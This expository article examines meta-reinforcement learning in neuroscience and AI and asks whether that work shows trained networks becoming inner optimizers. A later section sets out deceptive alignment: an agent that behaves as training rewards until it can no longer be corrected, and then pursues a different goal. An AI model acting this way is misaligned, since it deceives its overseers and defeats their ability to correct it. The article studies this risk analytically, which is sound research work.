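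Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain works like their network. In the standard account of dopamine, a chemical messenger, the neurons that release it signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this signal strengthens or weakens synapses. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also represent recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to do reinforcement learning of its own, and it was unclear why the brain would need two such systems.

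According to the theory, dopamine drives the outer learning by slowly adjusting the synapses of the prefrontal cortex and connected areas over many tasks. Eventually, these adjustments allow activity in those areas to carry out the fast inner learning by itself.

This would explain some puzzling observations. In one experiment, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them. Only one target brought juice, and the two swapped roles from time to time. Once a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other also changed, before it had any new experience of that target. Simple reinforcement would not produce this effect, because it updates only the value of the option the animal has just tried. The trained network reproduced it because its reward predictions came from its recurrent part, which had learned that the targets always swap together.

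Wang and colleagues ran six simulations of this kind, including the one of Harlow's task, and looked for broad resemblances rather than close fits to the data. The simulations show that the theory could be true, and the team suggested animal experiments to test whether it is. If the theory is right, disrupting dopamine signals during early training should interfere with animals' later ability to use a task's structure, and shutting down the prefrontal cortex should stop dopamine signals from reflecting that structure.

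Researchers train such networks by backpropagation, a method of calculating weight changes that brains are unlikely to use. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* (2024) addresses this objection with recurrent networks that learn to learn under more realistic constraints.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest thing to a frozen-weights test in animals. Mice licked left or right for water. One side was more likely to provide it, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a side.

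The researchers then interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, in three ways:

- In five mice, they used light to block an enzyme that synapses need in order to grow stronger. They did this after every choice for 30 training sessions, while leaving existing connections intact. These mice learned to use recent rewards more slowly than five control mice.
- In five other mice that were already experts, they applied the same block in every second session. It had no detectable effect, and the mice went on adjusting to rewards from trial to trial.
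- In further expert mice, they silenced the area's activity before about 13% of choices. On those trials the mice largely stopped taking recent rewards into account, and they mostly recovered on the next ones.

The silencing result is weak evidence alone, because an animal that stored its learning in synapses would also need neural activity to use it. Together with the finding that the block did not impair expert mice, it supports the idea that slow synaptic changes build a circuit whose activity then does the fast learning. Hattori and colleagues caution that other forms of plasticity, including short-term changes in how synapses release their signals, could still contribute. The rest of the brain could also change, whereas every weight was fixed in DeepMind's test. The mice practiced the same two-way choice throughout, so the experiment did not test fast learning about new objects.

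### Does dopamine train the fast learner?

The mouse study separates slow from fast learning but does not show that dopamine drives the slow part. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that it does. In its experiment, mice chose left or right, and each choice usually led to one of two reward ports and sometimes to the other. When one port was likely to give a reward, the other was not, and these odds reversed periodically.

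A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response to the other port on the next trial, so the mice had evidently learned that the ports were linked. Rewards also strongly influenced later choices, but when the researchers activated or inhibited dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome, those choices did not change.

This result is compatible with the core of the 2018 theory, in which the prefrontal cortex can get information about a reward from sources such as its taste, and dopamine matters mainly during training. It is harder to reconcile with an extension of the theory, in which dopamine also signals to the prefrontal cortex that a reward has arrived. Wang and colleagues had used the extension to explain why rats chose a lever less often after experimenters blocked dopamine when that lever delivered food.

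Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also offer a rival model. In their network, the part representing the cortex learns by predicting its next observation, not from reward, and dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help to select actions. The model reproduces their findings, so dopamine may not be needed to train fast learning in the cortex. But the mice were already highly trained when the experimenters manipulated their dopamine. Disrupting dopamine while the ability is still forming, as Wang and colleagues suggested, would test this more directly.

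### Recordings from 2026

To study how brain activity changes as animals learn to learn, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of four rats foraging in a maze with three patches. Each return visit within a patch made food there less likely, until the rat went to another patch, which restored the supply. At first the rats followed recent rewards. After several days they often left a good patch straight after being fed, made a brief visit elsewhere and came back.

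The activity that represented the value of leaving changed accordingly. Early in training, finding food and finding none pushed it in opposite directions, but later both pushed it toward leaving. In three of the four rats, the activity also came to reset more strongly when the animal entered a new patch, before it could know whether there was food. The rats' brains had changed how they responded to an outcome, as we would expect if they had acquired a new inner learning rule. The change also fits the evidence from Harlow's successors that a reward can signal an animal to shift as well as to stay. But Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses, and they accept that their support for the two-speed theory is indirect.

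*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the model by combining it with a theory of how a brain should weigh the benefits of a computation against the resources it uses. The resulting network reproduces activity patterns from the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, though this resemblance again shows only that the brain could work this way.

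The recent experiment most like Harlow's suggests a different explanation. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) taught three macaques which button to press for each of a series of new images. The monkeys generally learned later images faster. In the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, the activity for a given button press stayed much the same from one set of images to the next, while the activity for the images varied. The monkeys seem to have reused a stable pattern of activity for the decision and only had to connect new images to it.

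This is closer to what Lake and colleagues meant by learning to learn. A monkey that already has the decision pattern has less to learn, and could connect a new image to it through ordinary changes in synapses, without a second learning algorithm. These monkeys were much slower than Harlow's, needing many trials for each new pair of images. When the correct buttons for an old pair were swapped, they took longer to learn the new arrangement than they had taken to learn the original one, whereas Harlow's monkeys did better on reversals than on the original problems. The two groups may have learned to learn in different ways.

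## Is this evidence that training produces inner optimizers?

DeepMind's networks kept learning after researchers froze their weights, and in 2020 this result started an argument among writers on AI alignment. Some took it as an early case of training turning a network into an optimizer, perhaps with aims of its own. Others thought it was almost worthless as evidence on that question. Much of the disagreement came from treating three claims as one:

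- Training on many related tasks produces fast inner learning.
- The inner learning works by search, in which the network compares possible actions or plans and picks the one that scores best.
- The network pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

The frozen-weights test establishes fast inner learning in DeepMind's networks. Showing that they also search, or that they pursue a different goal from the one their makers intended, would require separate evidence, because a network can learn quickly without searching and can search while pursuing the intended goal.

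### What makes a network an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally and explicitly represents the objective that guides the search. A training procedure meets this definition because it searches through possible weights for those that earn more reward. If it produces a network that also meets this definition, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

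Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the designer who searched for a design that works. Hubinger and colleagues put most image-classifying networks in the same category, because training has optimized them but they do not optimize anything themselves.

Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the one used in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent might skillfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. A network could make the same mistake without any search, just from a habit of approaching red things. Search makes the mistake more worrying because a network that can plan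 may pursue the wrong goal effectively in new situations.

Hubinger and colleagues write in their review of related work that meta-RL "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". They cite two similar papers, the 2016 one by Wang's group and one by Duan and colleagues, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a network to do reinforcement learning of its own. Calling this work the closest is not the same as calling either network a mesa-optimizer, and they expected to see mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

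### Why the result seemed alarming

Nobody programmed the second learning algorithm in DeepMind's networks. Wang and colleagues describe it as independent of the first and more efficient. Matt Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, said in an interview (*Matt Botvinick*, 2020) that the second algorithm emerges as if out of thin air, and that nothing can stop this once the three conditions are in place.

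If he is right, developers might produce inner optimizers without intending to. Another argument is that humans, the only highly capable general learners we know of, can clearly plan. If the prefrontal cortex acquires its fast learning as Wang and colleagues propose, future AI systems trained in similar ways might acquire both fast learning and planning.

This argument drew on the 2018 paper as a whole, especially its lever tasks and its theory of dopamine, and relied little on Harlow's experiment. DeepMind's simulation of that experiment also fits poorly with the claim that nothing can stop the effect, since only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance.

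### Should anyone have been surprised?

One objection is that the result follows from elementary reinforcement learning theory. When a network's input doesn't show which lever is better, the best policy has to depend on what happened earlier, so successful training will produce a network whose choices depend on past rewards. Similarly, a network that plays Pong has to move the paddle according to where the ball is. We describe the Pong network as responding to its input and the lever network as learning, partly because researchers had already designed "learning algorithms" for lever problems.

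The effect could have been predictable even though DeepMind's researchers, who knew reinforcement learning well, presented it as new. They were writing for neuroscientists, and much of what was new was the proposal that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in this way. A predictable result can also be useful to someone who had not thought it through, but it can't help decide between explanations that all predict it. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 10 that a successful network searches internally. If networks with and without search are equally likely to solve the task, the odds after seeing it solved are still 1 to 10.

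The argument from the brain depends on the dopamine theory, not on surprise, and the evidence for that theory is mixed. It also depends on the brain's ability to plan coming from the same slow training. But much of that ability may have evolved rather than been learned, in which case the brain would be a poor example of search arising from reward alone.

### Search in Harlow's task

A network has very little to search for in Harlow's task. After the first trial, it only has to remember which photograph is rewarded and turn toward it. This takes even fewer rules than tic-tac-toe, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that training need not produce a mesa-optimizer for tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough for perfect play.

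Defenders of a richer interpretation reply that meta-RL networks do more than repeat the last rewarded choice. The networks appear to track the same quantities as an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a range of possibilities and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. For two independent levers whose payout probabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, these quantities are the numbers of wins and losses on each lever. If the left lever has paid out on 3 of 4 tries and the right on 1 of 2, the learner estimates their payout probabilities as (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, and (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 50%.

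This is good evidence that the lever networks don't use a crude trick. But a network can keep these counts just by adding 1 after each result, and training could fix in advance which lever to choose for any set of counts. The network would then behave like an ideal learner without comparing plans as it runs. In Harlow's task, a learner's choices can't show whether it is an ideal Bayesian learner or is following win-stay, lose-shift, because both make the same choices after the first trial.

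In the task with 11 levers, the network gave up reward on its first choice, which revealed the lever with a reward of 5. This looks more like planning, but the same lever was informative in every round, so training could have produced a fixed first choice followed by a rule for using the result.

Evan Hubinger argued on the podcast AXRP that a network that searches and one that relies on rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training, so behaviour in training cannot show which one training has produced. The two may behave very differently in new situations, which is why he wants to know how a network works inside. The frozen-weights test shows where the memory is, but not what the activations compute.

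### When would training favor search?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining possibilities in half. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* different situations, each of which requires its own policy. It costs *f(x)* bits to find an inner algorithm that can supply *x* bits in whatever situation it faces. The rest of the budget goes directly into tuning the network's behaviour and has to be divided among all the situations, so the total for each one is

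(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*.

An inner algorithm becomes more attractive as training becomes more varied. Suppose finding one takes 1,000 bits, and it then supplies 5 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, using the 1,000 bits for direct tuning instead would give each situation 100 bits, so direct tuning is better. With 1,000 situations, direct tuning would give each only 1 bit, so the inner algorithm is better.

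A single rule handles all of Harlow's hundreds of pairs, and the learner needs only one bit from the first trial to know which object to choose. The pairs are therefore less varied than they may look, whereas the model assumes that every situation requires a completely different policy. The model also counts any work done within a situation as optimization, whether or not the network compares options. It therefore gives a reason to expect adaptable networks after varied training, but Harlow's task is a poor test of whether they would search.

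### Does it have to be search?

Some critics think that requiring search makes the definition too narrow. Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. Selection considers many options and keeps the best, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. Control steers a single course toward a target, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on in a cold room. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, which Demski says "isn't obviously right". He concedes he has no precise formal definition of either.

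For trained networks, this becomes the distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control. DeepMind's networks are better candidates for mesa-control, since they use each outcome to adjust the next choice. The monkeys would count as mesa-controllers too, because by the end of training they reliably adjusted their choices to get food. A thermostat is harmless, but a controller that can learn might adapt to conditions its makers never expected while pursuing a bad goal. The broader definition therefore makes Harlow's result more relevant to alignment, but it also includes many more systems. If any policy that learns from experience counts as a mesa-optimizer, then every generally capable AI system is one, and the 2018 result hardly changes how likely we should think mesa-optimizers are.

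### Did the inner learner want something else?

Harlow's monkeys worked for food throughout. Training made them better at finding it, but nothing in the results suggests that it also gave them a new goal. Some of their mistakes do look like signs of another goal, especially the response-shift errors, which Harlow attributed to a tendency to explore. But on his account training suppressed that tendency, which is the opposite of what an inner alignment failure would require.

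Training also kept the networks' inner learning because it earned more reward, and nothing in the tests separated that reward from another goal the networks might have been pursuing. In a test similar to the maze with blue doors, researchers could train a network on tasks where a visible signal always accompanies the reward, then separate the two and see which one the network follows.

One side of the 2020 debate argued that outer learning would correct an inner learner whose goal had drifted. On this view, the inner algorithm exists only because it served the original goal, so when it stops serving that goal, rewards fall and further training changes it. In the brain, this slower outer learning seems to take days rather than generations. People who have become too specialized in an old skill gradually relearn when conditions change.

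The reply was that an inner learner can influence the experience that outer learning depends on. An ascetic who avoids temptation never receives the rewards that might change his habits, and praise from other ascetics reinforces the habits he has. The outer process can correct only observed behaviour. Correction also has to be ongoing, and it stops once the network's weights are frozen.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme version, which they call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent goes through five rounds, and training can change it only after the first two. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training will change its goal and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it will reach B three times. To follow this strategy, the agent must care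 about later rounds, understand what training is selecting for and expect that training will eventually be unable to change it.

DeepMind's lever-playing networks show no sign of such understanding. The researchers reset the networks' activations after every round, which left them no running memory for planning across rounds. Harlow's monkeys could remember earlier problems, but they had no reason to hide a preference from an experimenter who was giving them what they wanted.

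### The brain as a steered learner

Participants in the debate often treated the prefrontal cortex as a mesa-optimizer produced by dopamine. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI alignment, thinks this is an inaccurate description of the brain within one lifetime. In the 2019 paper, an outer process searches through possible algorithms and may find one that optimizes. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, describes an alternative called a steered optimizer. It has its learning algorithm from the start, and another system keeps sending it rewards and other signals that shape its goals.

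A later account of his work, Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, calls the two parts of the brain a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly innate and sets the goals and reward signals that guide the learning. A steered learner can still go wrong. It might come to value something that usually accompanies a reward, such as a clever turn of phrase that once won praise, and keep pursuing it long after the praise has stopped.

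On this view, Harlow's monkeys already had a capable learning system and a taste for food before the first problem, and the training taught them how to get food in one kind of situation. This view fits older theories of learning sets, such as Medin's, more easily than the idea that a new optimizer formed inside the monkeys does. However, the delay experiments suggest that training changed which kind of memory the monkeys relied on.

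### Learning in one life and evolution

Evolution is the most famous example of inner misalignment, and it is easy to confuse with Harlow's result. Natural selection favored organisms that left more descendants, but it produced humans, who plan for many other goals and sometimes choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this case to explain their terms. They call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that this can happen, but they do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

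*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes learning as nested processes and gives Harlow's monkeys as an example of one level, learning to learn within a single life. Each monkey did both the slow and the fast learning, and the same food rewarded both.

Evolution had far less control over its results than AI developers have over theirs. Genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but natural selection cannot correct each mistake an animal makes during its life. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern, in which a slow outer test such as death or bankruptcy trains and restrains a faster inner process that may be misguided. AI developers can apply corrections much more often and choose more directly what to reward.

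That is a reason to be careful with the analogy, but the underlying problem remains. If several goals earn the same reward in training, frequent correction cannot favor one over another until a situation arises in which they conflict. The evolutionary case at least has a clear gap between the outer and inner goals, which Harlow's experiment lacks.

### Language models and agents

Language models made fast inner learning familiar. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could often do a new task better when its prompt included a few examples, with no change to its weights. GPT-3 is not a recurrent network, but it can use the earlier text each time it produces a word, so the text serves as its memory. Recurrence is therefore only one way to provide the memory that inner learning needs.

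Researchers disagree about how much of this is really learning. A model that has seen a lot of arithmetic may use the examples only to recognize that the current task is arithmetic. Even a weather forecaster that has learned that long rainy spells tend to continue will predict rain more accurately after several wet days, without containing a separate learning algorithm. There is probably a continuum between recognizing a known task and working out an unfamiliar one. Harlow's task is near the recognition end, because a trained animal already knows what kind of problem it faces.

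Recent work on small networks also supports the claim about fast inner learning. *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) reports that recurrent networks simpler than the standard designs still learn to exploit the relationship between two levers. How they do this remains to be studied, so the result is not evidence of search. The changes that Sun and colleagues found in rats' brains also support the claim, but they do not show that the rats were comparing plans.

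Evidence about search has to come from inside a model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, activated candidate rhyme words before starting the line that would end with one of them. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line that ended with another rhyme. This is planning, and because it involves several candidates, it is closer to search than anything in Harlow's task. Many agents built on language models also write out possible plans and compare them before acting, which is visible search, though developers often train or instruct them to do it. Neither case shows a goal that differs from the one training rewarded, since planning a rhyme helps the model write the poem the user asked for.
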